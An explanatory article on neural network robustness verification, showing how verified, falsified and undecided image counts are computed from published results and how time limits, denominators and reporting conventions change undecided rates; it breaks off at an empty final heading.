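# Undecided-image rates in neural network robustness verification, and how the time-out affects them

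## What a robustness verifier does with one image

Neural network robustness verification is a branch of formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs mathematically. A robustness verifier is a program that tries to determine whether any small change to a given input, usually an image, can make a classifier choose a different class. For some images, it stops with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The share of such images in a test set is the undecided rate, which depends on the network, the verifier and the time allowed per image.

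### Classifiers, adversarial examples and local robustness

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, as a list of pixel values, and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score, argmax f(x). Most published numbers on undecided images come from classifiers for two public collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains grey-scale images of the ten handwritten digits. Its images are 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. Both collections include 10,000 test images not used in training. Researchers usually scale the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

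A classifier can score well on such a test set and still misclassify images that look no different to a person. An adversarial example is an image that differs very slightly from a correctly classified one but that the classifier assigns to another class. The documentation for MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness*, a MATLAB function, shows a photograph of bell peppers that is classified as "pillow" after a change too faint to see.

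To prove that no such image exists, one first has to fix what "slightly" means. The usual choice is the maximum norm, which looks only at the pixel that changes most. The ε-ball around an image x is then

B_ε(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i },

where ε is the perturbation radius. Despite the name, this ball is a box: every pixel may move up or down by as much as ε, independently of the others and all at once. Common values are 0.1 for MNIST, a tenth of the way from black to white, and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which is two or eight steps on the scale of 256 levels that ordinary image files use. In the form that Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give it, the network is locally robust at x when

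argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ in B_ε(x).

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) compare with the image's true label instead and require x′ to be a valid image, with all pixels between 0 and 1. The choice of label makes no difference for a correctly classified image.

A verifier cannot test every x′ one by one. Even if only whole grey levels count, the box around an MNIST image at ε = 0.1 contains more than 10^1,000 images. A proof has to use the structure of the network to cover all of them together.

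### ReLUs, and bounds from layer to layer

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and in most of the networks covered here then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Weighted sums are linear and easy to reason about, but the ReLU has a kink at zero, which makes some units harder to handle. Suppose z stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u for all images in the ε-ball. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases the unit is stable and behaves as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and a proof has to allow for both behaviours. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found an average of only 121 possibly unstable units per image at ε = 0.1.

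The cheapest way to get l and u is interval arithmetic, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, sets out step by step. Start with the range of each pixel. For each unit in the first layer, work out the lowest and highest weighted sum these ranges allow, and apply the ReLU to both ends. The results are the input ranges for the next layer, and so on up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image is verified. (In practice verifiers do better by bounding the difference between two scores directly.)

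These ranges are exact in the first layer but usually too wide in later layers, because interval arithmetic treats units as independent when they all depend on the same pixels. Albarghouthi's smallest example adds x and −x. The sum is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

This loss can be repaired as long as every ReLU is stable. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that subtracts a unit computing x + y from one computing 2x + 3y, with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Plain intervals put the output in [0, 22], which is too wide to show that it stays below 20. Both units are always positive, so a verifier can carry the formulas through instead of the ranges and find that the output is x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16]. This doesn't work for an unstable ReLU, because it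 has no single linear formula.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with two inputs and three ReLUs that computes the larger of its inputs:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = max(x₁, x₂).

This is the score of class B, and class A has a constant score of 1.8. The "image" is the pair (0, 0), which belongs to class A. With ε = 1, each input ranges over [−1, 1]. The score of B never exceeds 1 there, so the classifier is locally robust at this image. The verifier tries to prove this using bounds.

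Using interval bounds, the first weighted sum, x₁ − x₂, lies in [−2, 2], and the other two lie in [−1, 1], so all three ReLUs are unstable. Their outputs lie in [0, 2], [0, 1] and [0, 1]. The highest score these ranges allow for B is 2 + 1 − 0 = 3, which is above 1.8, so the proof fails. No input produces a score of 3, because the first ReLU outputs 2 only when x₂ = −1 and the second outputs 1 only when x₂ = 1.

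A relaxation is a larger, simpler region that contains every point the ReLU can produce. The standard one for an unstable ReLU with output y is a triangle:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the first unit the upper edge is (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, and for the second it is (x₂ + 1)/2. The third unit enters with a minus sign, so we use the lower bound on its output, which is 0. When we add the three terms, x₂ cancels and the score of B is at most x₁/2 + 3/2, hence at most 2. This bound is tighter than 3 but still above 1.8.

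An exact encoding leaves no such slack. It adds a variable a that may only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These conditions force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0, which are the two behaviours of the ReLU. Using one such variable per unstable ReLU turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and a MILP solver would return the true maximum of 1. If a can instead take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions give the triangle again, as Liao and colleagues prove. The relaxation therefore drops only the requirement that a be 0 or 1. This greatly reduces the computation needed, but the verifier can then no longer prove that this image is robust.

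A compromise is to split on a single unit. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU equals x₁ − x₂ exactly, and triangles for the other two give a bound of 1.5. Where x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and the bound is 1. Both bounds are below 1.8, so the image is verified. Branch and bound applies such splits systematically, and each further split can double the number of cases.

In the example, the three hidden units have no added constants, so all the bounds grow in proportion to the radius ε. The interval bound is 3ε, the triangle bound is 2ε, and the true value is ε. Intervals can therefore prove robustness for ε below 0.6 and triangles for ε below 0.9, while the classifier is robust for every ε below 1.8. Real networks also have gaps between the radius a method can prove and the true one. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues computed the smallest change that produces an adversarial example,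 and the largest radius that several relaxation methods could certify was less than half that size.

### The attack and the proof search

A verification run usually has two stages. The first is an attack, a quick search for a counterexample, commonly by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a point in the ε-ball, computes which direction of pixel changes most favours a wrong class, and takes a small step that way. It then moves any pixel that has left its allowed range back to the nearest limit, and repeats the process, often from many starting points. If it reaches an image that the network puts in another class, that image is an adversarial example and the original is falsified. This can be confirmed by running the network once on the adversarial example.

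A failed attack does not show that the image is robust. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their own exact method on an MNIST network at ε = 0.4. PGD produced a misclassification for 39.22% of the test images, but the true figure was 48.98%, so the attack missed nearly 10% of the test images.

The second half is the proof search. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how one entrant, NNV, first tries a fixed number of simulated inputs. If none is a counterexample, NNV bounds the network's outputs with a coarse approximation. If that is inconclusive, it moves to a finer one, then to an exact analysis where possible, until it has a proof or runs out of time. The two halves can overlap. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, treat verification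 as a satisfiability problem, in which the task is to determine whether any input in the allowed region gives an unwanted output. An exact search for such an input proves robustness if it finishes without finding one, and otherwise yields the counterexample.

So a correctly classified image ends up in one of three states:

- verified, when the verifier has proved local robustness;
- falsified, when it has found an adversarial example within ε;
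- undecided, when the run ends with neither.

Names for the three outcomes vary. Shmuel and Katz write UNSAT for a proof and SAT for a counterexample, while the competition uses "holds" and "violated". The third outcome is called "unknown", "timeout" or "unproven". In the hand-worked example, a verifier that uses only intervals or triangles would leave the image undecided, because no counterexample exists and the bounds are too loose for a proof.

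MathWorks prints an output of this kind in its documentation. The example takes 500 random test images of handwritten digits, allows each pixel to change by 0.01, and runs α-CROWN, a method that adjusts the lower edge of each relaxation to tighten the final bounds. After 274.7 seconds the counts are:

| Verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| verified | 493 |
| violated | 2 |
| unproven | 5 |

The function checks against the true label, so an image that the network misclassifies before any change would also count as violated. The five unproven images were left undecided because the method's bounds were not tight enough, not because it hit a time limit. A second example on the same page runs CROWN, which takes less compute, on the same network. Of 500 images, it verifies 38, finds none violated and leaves 462 unproven. The two results are not directly comparable because the second example's code sets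 the change to 0.1, although the accompanying text still gives 0.01.

In other work, images stay undecided because the verifier runs out of time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of how to isolate the parts of a network responsible for a task, allowed 45 seconds of branch and bound per query and reported any query unfinished by then as unknown.

### Sound and complete verifiers

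A sound verifier never reports an image as robust when it is not. Relaxations preserve this guarantee because they only add possibilities, so a proof that covers the larger region also covers the real one. In practice, the guarantee is slightly weaker. LeCates and Wu (2026) note in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that their tool, like other leading ones, uses floating-point arithmetic, so it is sound only up to rounding errors.

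A complete verifier would reach a verdict on every image if it had unlimited time and memory. Exact encodings and branch and bound can be complete on ReLU networks, but a method that stops after one relaxation is not. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot verify, even with more computing time.

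In practice, verifiers run with a time limit, which makes the distinction between complete and incomplete ones less sharp. Tjeng and colleagues observed that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it resolves only some of the images. A longer limit can let it resolve more. They stopped their own complete verifier after 1,200 seconds per image. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, it reached that limit for 0.31% of the images. It did worse on an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs, where an earlier, incomplete verifier proved robustness for 372 images on which the complete one had run out of time.

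## How undecided images are counted

Verified, falsified and undecided are outcomes for images that the network classifies correctly. Test images that it misclassifies before any pixel is changed need a separate group, because robustness at such an image does not count in the network's favour. For example, a network may classify a certain 4 as a 9 everywhere in the ε-ball. Under the definition that compares classes with argmax f(x), it is locally robust at that image even though its classification is wrong.

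A test set of N images splits into M misclassified, F falsified, V verified and U undecided images. Each image belongs to exactly one group, so M + F + V + U = N.

### The formula

Three published percentages are enough to recover all four groups. In terms of the counts, they are:

accuracy = (F + V + U)/N

robustness upper bound = (V + U)/N

verified accuracy = V/N

Subtracting the third from the second leaves U/N:

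undecided rate = robustness upper bound − verified accuracy.

True robust accuracy is the share of images that are both correctly classified and locally robust. It includes every verified image and no misclassified or falsified one. If k of the U undecided images are robust, true robust accuracy is (V + k)/N, where V is the number of verified images and N is the total number of images. Since k is unknown, true robust accuracy could be anywhere from V/N to (V + U)/N. The undecided rate, U/N, is the width of that range.

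Liao and colleagues count an image as undecided if the tested verifier cannot verify it and α,β-CROWN cannot falsify it. α,β-CROWN is a verifier that combines α-CROWN's adjustable bounds with branch and bound. They use the first 100 images of each test set, so each count is also a percentage.

The MNIST network 5×100 has 500 ReLUs and is tested on 100 images at ε = 0.026. Its accuracy is 99%, so 1 image is misclassified. The upper bound on robust accuracy is 90%, so 99 − 90 = 9 images are falsified. With a limit of 10 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN verifies 33 images, which leaves 90 − 33 = 57 undecided. The true robust accuracy on these images could be anything from 33% to 90%.

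The same arithmetic gives the four groups for all seven of their networks at the 10-second limit:

| Network | ε | Misclassified | Falsified | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 0.026 | 1 | 9 | 33 | 57 |
| MNIST 5×200 | 0.015 | 1 | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| MNIST 8×100 | 0.026 | 3 | 11 | 23 | 63 |
| MNIST 8×200 | 0.015 | 3 | 6 | 35 | 56 |
| MNIST 6×500 | 0.035 | 0 | 6 | 41 | 53 |
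| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 22 | 16 | 34 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8/255 | 71 | 4 | 25 | 0 |

Liao and colleagues also list the undecided shares separately, and these match the subtraction for every network, here and at the two longer time limits they tried. Their phrase "neither falsified nor verified" excludes misclassified images, although read literally it could include them. If it did, the ResNet would have at least 71% undecided instead of 0%.

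That row also shows that a low undecided rate is poor evidence of a network's quality. The ResNet's training made it easy to verify, and α,β-CROWN settles every image, so we know its exact robust accuracy on this sample, which is only 25%.

If the 100 images are typical of the full test set of 10,000, a share of 57% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so differences of a few points between networks may be due to chance.

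### The choice of denominator

Some papers do not divide by all images. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for perturbations that change only a few pixels, but each by any amount. Here ε is the number of pixels changed, not the size of the change. For a 28 by 28 image and ε = 5, the verifier must cover about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels.

Deng and colleagues first run an attack on the test images. They set aside every image with a known adversarial example within the budget, including examples that earlier verifiers found. The correctly classified images that remain are the "candidates", and the reported success rate is the share of candidates verified. In the notation above, there are V + U candidates, so the denominator of this rate is the robustness upper bound.

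The fully connected MNIST classifier afc1 classifies all 100 test images correctly. Of these, 54 have known adversarial examples at ε = 6, which leaves 46 candidates for verification. FocusBranch verifies 29 of them within its limit of 1,800 seconds per image and leaves 17 undecided, which is 37% of the candidates but 17% of all test images.

When the network also misclassifies some unperturbed images, a third option is to divide by the number of correctly classified images. Here are four of their networks at ε = 6, each tested on 100 images. The two whose names begin with "afc" classify MNIST digits, and the other two classify clothing images from Fashion-MNIST.

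| Network | Correctly classified | Candidates | Undecided | Share of all images | Share of correctly classified | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| afc1 | 100 | 46 | 17 | 17% | 17% | 37% |
| afc2 | 100 | 68 | 30 | 30% | 30% | 44% |
| bcv6 | 83 | 45 | 27 | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| bcv7 | 86 | 47 | 43 | 43% | 50% | 91% |

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. FocusBranch leaves 30% of all images undecided on afc2 and 27% on bcv6, but 44% of the candidates on afc2 and 60% on bcv6. The order changes because misclassifications and known adversarial examples rule out 55 of bcv6's images but only 32 of afc2's, so a similar number of undecided images is a larger share of bcv6's remaining candidates.

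A rate over candidates also rises with ε because the number of undecided images grows while the number of candidates shrinks. On afc1, as ε goes from 3 to 4, 5 and 6, the number of undecided images rises from 0 to 2, 5 and 17, and the number of candidates falls from 90 to 72, 57 and 46 because a larger budget makes attacks easier. Between ε = 5 and ε = 6, the undecided share of all images more than triples, from 5% to 17%, while the undecided share of candidates more than quadruples, from 9% to 37%.

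Each denominator suits a different purpose. Dividing by all images puts the rate on the same scale as accuracy and makes the subtraction formula work. Dividing by correctly classified images stops a poor classifier from getting a low undecided rate merely because most of its images never reach the verifier. Dividing by candidates best describes the verifier's own performance, because it leaves out only images that no sound verifier could have proved robust. However, this denominator depends on the attack, and a stronger attack would move some undecided images into the falsified group.

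It is easy to convert one rate to another if the paper gives the counts. For MNIST 5×100, the 57 undecided images are 57% of all images, 58% of the correctly classified ones and 63% of those not falsified. For CNN-B-Adv, which misclassifies 22 images, the figures are 28%, 36% and 45%. The gap between the two networks is 29 percentage points when all images are counted and 18 when only those not falsified are counted.

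The overall undecided share also depends on the denominator. Across all networks and budgets, Deng and colleagues report that 2,799 of 3,189 candidates were verified, or 87.8%. The other 390 were undecided, which is 12.2% of the candidates but 8.8% of all 4,420 combinations of image, network and budget in the experiments.

### Filtering before the count

Deng and colleagues publish the number of images they set aside, so a reader can add them back into the count. Benchmarks often come already filtered. The 2025 verification competition described by Kaulen and colleagues included a benchmark for local robustness on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255. It used two small vision transformers, which are networks that cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another.

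The benchmark's proposers ran a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and removed every image for which it found an adversarial example. They also removed the images that a basic method similar to CROWN could easily verify. They presumably removed misclassified images too, since such an image is its own counterexample. The two networks have accuracies of about 60% and 62%, so misclassification alone would rule out roughly four images in ten. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

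The undecided rate on this benchmark covers only the hard images left after removing those that are misclassified, successfully attacked or quickly verified. In a made-up example, a network misclassifies 400 of 1,000 images, an attack succeeds on 250 more and a quick method verifies another 200, which leaves 150. If a verifier then proves 90 of these robust, the 60 undecided images are 40% of the filtered set but 6% of the original set.

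This kind of filtering can only raise the undecided rate if the verifier under test would also have decided the removed images, because it then removes only decided images. The size of the increase depends on how many images were removed. The benchmark's description doesn't give that number, so readers can't convert a result on the benchmark into a share of the CIFAR-10 test set from the description alone.

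For the competition's benchmark on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the proposers dropped images that plain CROWN could verify but kept some with adversarial examples, around 18% of the total. They kept these to check the verifiers, because a tool that reports such an image as robust must be unsound. The transformer benchmark largely lacks this check, as its proposers acknowledge. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, α,β-CROWN verified 100 and falsified 29, leaving 71 (35.5%) undecided. This rate is not comparable with one from the transformer benchmark, even for the same verifier, because the two benchmarks exclude different images.

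### Time-outs, errors and abstentions

The time-out rate is the share of images on which the verifier reaches its time limit. It is often close to the undecided rate, but it can be lower or higher. It can be lower because a verifier may also stop early when its bounds are too loose, or crash, for instance when memory runs out. The competition's rules list "timeout", "runtime error" and "unknown" separately but score them the same, and all three leave a correctly classified image undecided unless another method falsifies it. MathWorks' α-CROWN example had five undecided images and no time-outs. The time-out rate can be higher because an image on which the verifier times out counts as falsified if a separate attack has found an adversarial example.

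An image recorded as timed out may not have been run to the time limit. FocusBranch estimates in advance how long each image will take, and if the estimate is more than twice the limit, Deng and colleagues skip the image and record it as timed out. They point out that skipping an image can only make the verifier miss a proof, so their verified counts are, if anything, too low.

A classifier's error rate, M/N, is the share of images it misclassifies without any perturbation, so computing it requires no verifier. The ResNet above has an error rate of 71% and an undecided rate of 0%, while the MNIST network 6×500 has an error rate of 0% and an undecided rate of 53%. The robust error rate counts an image as an error if the network misclassifies any point in its ε-ball. For MNIST 5×100, this rate is between 10% and 67%, and the undecided images account for the whole gap. A paper that reports one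 minus verified accuracy as the error counts every undecided image as a failure.

Verifier errors can make an undecided rate meaningless, because the four groups are disjoint only if the verifier is sound and the counterexamples are real. Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for computing bounds, out of their comparison because it reported some images with known adversarial examples as verified. They traced the fault to the library's code, not the underlying method. For perturbations of a few pixels, the code relies on all inputs lying between 0 and 1, but some of their networks take inputs outside that range.

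The CIFAR-100 results of the competition contain a larger discrepancy. The table that Kaulen and colleagues give lists 190 of the 200 instances as verified by the entrant NNV and 29 as falsified by α,β-CROWN, so at least 19 instances have both verdicts. At face value, NNV has an undecided rate of 5%, against 35.5% for α,β-CROWN, but if the counterexamples are valid, NNV's rate is low partly because some of its proofs are wrong. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may be the reason. When the organisers rescored the competition, allowing for tiny rounding differences in the counterexample checks, they recorded 19 incorrect results for NNV.

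Finally, some papers on certified robustness report an abstention rate, which comes from randomized smoothing. This technique builds a new classifier around the original network instead of analysing the network itself. The new classifier runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the class with the most votes. A clear enough majority guarantees, with a small probability of error from the sampling, that small changes to the image cannot alter the result. If the vote is too close to name a winner at the chosen confidence level, the classifier abstains.

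A classifier that abstains gives no answer, whereas the network classifies an undecided image correctly but there is no proof that it does the same for nearby images. More random copies can resolve a close vote that led to an abstention, while an undecided image needs tighter bounds, a longer search or a better attack. The abstention rate and the undecided rate describe different classifiers, so they can't be added together or compared as if they were the same quantity.

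## Why undecided images are reported instead of a pass or a fail

A two-way report would be easier to read: every image passes or fails, and a single percentage describes the network. Verification papers often publish a third count all the same. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), for instance, sorts its results into "certified", "falsified" and "unknown". The argument for the third count has three premises:

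1. A missing proof does not show that an adversarial example exists.
2. A failed attack does not show that the image is robust.
3. For an undecided image, a missing proof and a failed attack are all that the run has produced.

An adversarial example within ε of an undecided image either exists or doesn't, but the run has not established which. Any pass or fail recorded for the image therefore comes from a convention rather than a finding about the network.

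### Testing the first two premises

Problems with known answers provide a direct test of the first premise. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 problems that are robust by design and gave five leading verifiers 600 seconds for each. In one family of problems, the score of the right class is a positive constant Γ plus an average of terms of the form

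ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c,

where s depends on the image, and every other class scores 0. Because the ReLU never decreases, no term can be negative. The right class therefore scores at least Γ and wins on every possible input. That proof takes two sentences, yet none of the five verifiers solved more than 36 of the 46 problems in this family, and the weakest solved 31. A rule that turns missing proofs into failures would imply adversarial examples that cannot exist.

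The second premise can be tested by checking whether attacks find adversarial examples that are known to exist. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes networks trained to contain planted adversarial examples. The benchmark keeps only the examples that several strong attacks fail to find, and 22 of its 26 networks have at least seven of them. These examples tend to lie very close to the decision boundary, where the correct class scores only slightly below another class. Tjeng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks without planted examples, where PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example was almost ε away from the image. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every problem in the 2025 competition's version of SoundnessBench has a counterexample, so a claimed proof probably indicates a bug in the verifier.

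The second premise also weakens part of the evidence for the first. Of the 225 problems Troxell and colleagues used, 22 use polynomials instead of ReLUs. For those 22, they checked robustness with a numerical search from 50 starting points and kept the problem if the search found no violation. Such a search is a failed attack, so those labels are less certain than the others. The family described above does not depend on such a search.

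### The bounds of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake

The paper by Tjeng and colleagues, first posted in 2017 and published in 2019, is an early example of reporting undecided images. It gives each network's adversarial error (also called the robust error rate), which is 100% minus its true robust accuracy. Where the verifier reached its 1,200-second time limit on some images, the paper gives lower and upper bounds on this error instead of a single number.

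The table shows the five MNIST networks tested at ε = 0.1. The last three columns, calculated from the bounds, show the robust accuracy that a pass-or-fail report would give under three conventions. "Dropped" means the robust share of the images left after removing the undecided ones.

| Network | Adversarial error | Undecided | Counted as failures | Counted as passes | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
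| LP-CNN-B | 2.73–2.74% | 0.01% | 97.26% | 97.27% | 97.27% |
| LP-CNN-A | 4.38% | 0% | 95.62% | 95.62% | 95.62% |
| Adv-CNN-A | 4.21–7.21% | 3.00% | 92.79% | 95.79% | 95.66% |
| Adv-MLP-B | 9.74% | 0% | 90.26% | 90.26% | 90.26% |
| SDP-MLP-A | 14.36–30.81% | 16.45% | 69.19% | 85.64% | 82.81% |

The first part of each network's name is its training method. "Adv" networks were trained on adversarial examples found by PGD, and "LP" and "SDP" networks were trained to keep a computed worst-case bound low. CNN-A and CNN-B are convolutional networks, and the two MLPs are fully connected.

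Counting undecided images as failures gives verified accuracy, and counting them as passes gives the robustness upper bound, so true robust accuracy lies between the two. For SDP-MLP-A, 1,645 of the 10,000 test images are undecided, so the bounds are more than 16 percentage points apart. The paper covers eleven combinations of network and ε on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Five have exact results, and in five of the other six the bounds are at most 3 points apart.

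Even a small share of undecided images can change which network ranks higher. LP-CNN-A and Adv-CNN-A have the same architecture but were trained differently, so comparing them gives evidence about which training method works better. If undecided images count as failures, LP-CNN-A scores 2.83 points higher. If they count as passes, Adv-CNN-A scores 0.17 points higher, and if they are dropped, it scores 0.04 points higher. The bounds are 95.62% for LP-CNN-A and 92.79–95.79% for Adv-CNN-A, so they do not establish which network is more robust.

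### Counting undecided images as failures

Counting undecided images as failures never overstates robustness, provided the verifier is sound. It is harmless as long as the report puts "at least" before the result. Without those words, a reader may take the result as a measurement of the network, although it can depend more on the verifier.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, applied three proof methods to the same 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1. Two of their networks, Grad-NN and LP-NN, have a single hidden layer of 500 units. Grad-NN was trained to do well under a bound based on the network's gradient, and LP-NN under one based on linear relaxation. The first three rows give the share of images that each method failed to certify, and the last gives the share that PGD caused the network to misclassify.

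| Method | Grad-NN | LP-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 97% | 22% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% |
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% |

If undecided images count as failures, the robust accuracy of Grad-NN is 3% with linear relaxation, 65% with the gradient bound and 80% with the semidefinite relaxation, which considers the units jointly and took about 25 minutes per image. Linear relaxation makes LP-NN look far more robust than Grad-NN, the gradient bound makes it look far less robust, and the semidefinite relaxation makes the two look equally robust. The PGD attack succeeds on 15% of the images for Grad-NN, which leaves 82%, 20% and 5% undecided under the three methods. The network and the images are the same each time, so the undecided rate depends on the verifier as well as the network.

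Grad-NN is the 500-ReLU network that Tjeng and colleagues call SDP-MLP-A. An earlier verifier proved it robust on 372 images that their verifier left undecided. Adding those proofs would cut the undecided images from 1,645 to 1,273 and lower the upper bound on adversarial error from 30.81% to 27.09%. The earlier verifier was weaker overall, with an upper bound of 34.77%, so each verifier could prove robustness on some images that the other couldn't. The semidefinite relaxation later lowered the bound to 20%. If the 1,000 images it was tested on are typical, roughly two thirds of the images that Tjeng and colleagues left undecided were robust.

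More recent results show larger errors of this kind. Liao and colleagues ran a second method on the images that α,β-CROWN had left undecided after 10 seconds. On the MNIST network 5×100, this cut the undecided share from 57% to 13%. At least 44 of the 57 undecided images were therefore robust. Counting all 57 as failures would have put robust accuracy at 33% when it was at least 77%.

### Counting undecided images as passes

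The opposite convention counts an image as robust unless an attack finds an adversarial example. The result depends on the attack and cannot understate robustness, as long as the adversarial examples are valid. Tjeng and colleagues obtained exact results for four versions of CNN-A, each trained with the LP method and tested at a different ε. Compared with those results, PGD alone would have overstated robust accuracy by 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 1.14 at 0.2, 3.09 at 0.3 and 9.76 at 0.4. Because the error grew with ε, a comparison across these values would have understated the decline in robustness.

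Undecided images are also unlikely to be typical ones. Raghunathan and colleagues measured the right class's lead over its closest rival after a PGD attack. This margin averaged 4.5 for images that the semidefinite relaxation certified and 1.2 for those it didn't. The researchers suggest that a stronger attack might succeed on the many uncertified images with very small margins. A missing proof can therefore be a reason to suspect a failure, though it doesn't establish one.

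The verification competition uses a form of this convention because the organisers need correct answers to score verifiers, and most of the problems come without them. According to Troxell and colleagues, the organisers treat a problem as robust if no verifier finds a valid counterexample, even when some verifiers time out. This rule is reasonable for scoring, but it gives no independent evidence that the network is robust.

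### Dropping undecided images

A third option is to leave the undecided images out and report the robust share of the rest. This looks neutral, and it can work well. The four exact results for CNN-A allow a test of all three conventions. Suppose that the only evidence available had been the PGD attacks and the best proofs published before Tjeng and colleagues' work. The reported robust accuracy would then have been:

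| ε | Undecided | Counted as failures | Counted as passes | Dropped | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 8.0% | 82.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 12.3% | 65.0% | 77.3% | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 23.3% | 37.5% | 60.8% | 48.9% | 51.0% |

Dropping comes closest in every row. To see when it can be trusted, let u be the undecided share of all images, d the robust share of the decided images and q the robust share of the undecided ones. True robust accuracy is (1 − u)d + uq, while dropping reports d. The error is therefore

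d − [(1 − u)d + uq] = u(d − q).

Excluding undecided images causes little error if there are few of them or if they are robust about as often as the decided ones. In the row for ε = 0.3, close to 74% of both groups are robust, so the error is almost zero even though an eighth of the images are excluded. This can be known only from the exact results, because the run itself leaves q unknown.

We can expect q to differ from d, in a direction that depends on the attack and the proof method. A good attack quickly removes most of the non-robust images, so the undecided ones are mostly robust and dropping them understates robustness. This happened on the MNIST network 8×100. Dropping the 63 images left undecided at the 10-second limit leaves 37, of which 23 are verified, so the reported robust accuracy would be 62%. Liao and colleagues showed with their second method that the true figure was at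 least 71%. If the attack is weak and the proof method strong, the undecided images can be mostly non-robust, and dropping them overstates robustness.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* is a recent example of excluding undecided cases. The researchers compared two groups of circuits, which are isolated parts of a network. They found the first group by testing sample inputs and the second by verification. A circuit counted as robust if its output stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every input within ε of a batch of, usually, three examples. For the first group, they reported robustness only over batches on which the verifier reached a verdict in time, and said they did this for fairness.

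The main results exclude 1% of batches on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB and 5% on TaxiNet, a set of runway images for steering aircraft on the ground. The published figures are enough to work out how much this could matter:

| Dataset | Robust among decided batches | Reported | Possible range over all batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 of 99 | 19.2% | 19–20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46 of 99 | 46.5% | 46–47% |
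| GTSRB | 35 of 127 | 27.6% | 27–29% |
| TaxiNet | 9 of 95 | 9.5% | 9–14% |

The verified circuits score 100% on all four datasets, so the excluded batches could not change the study's main comparison. They matter more in a side experiment that varies the tolerance on TaxiNet. At the strictest setting, the reported robustness is 32.1%. The percentages, standard errors and average time-out rate imply that 26 of 81 decided batches were robust and another 19 were excluded, so the robust share of all 100 batches could be anywhere from 26% to 45%. The same calculation gives only two excluded batches at the loosest setting. The number of exclusions therefore depended on the tolerance, and the percentages at different tolerances describe different sets of batches.

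### The objection from guarantees

An engineer who is allowed to rely only on proved behaviour may reply that the undecided category is a distraction, because an undecided image is no more useful to them than a falsified one. On this view, a network with 33% of images verified is 33% usable, and it makes no difference how many of the other 67% are undecided or falsified.

This is correct about what the engineer can rely on today, and the small margins of many uncertified images show that the caution is justified. But a three-way report still includes verified accuracy, so the engineer loses nothing. It also helps the engineer decide what to do next, because falsified and undecided images call for different remedies. No sound verifier can prove a falsified image robust at that ε, so the options are to change the network or accept a smaller radius, and the adversarial example shows what went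 wrong. An undecided image may need only a better proof method, more time or a stronger attack, without any change to the network.

The 33% and 67% come from the MNIST network 5×100, where the second method of Liao and colleagues proved 44 more images robust without retraining the network. An engineer who saw only "67% failed" might have replaced a network that was robust on at least 77% of the images. Troxell and colleagues argue against treating all time-outs as equivalent failures, because different obstacles call for different improvements to the verifier.

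### A low undecided rate is not robustness

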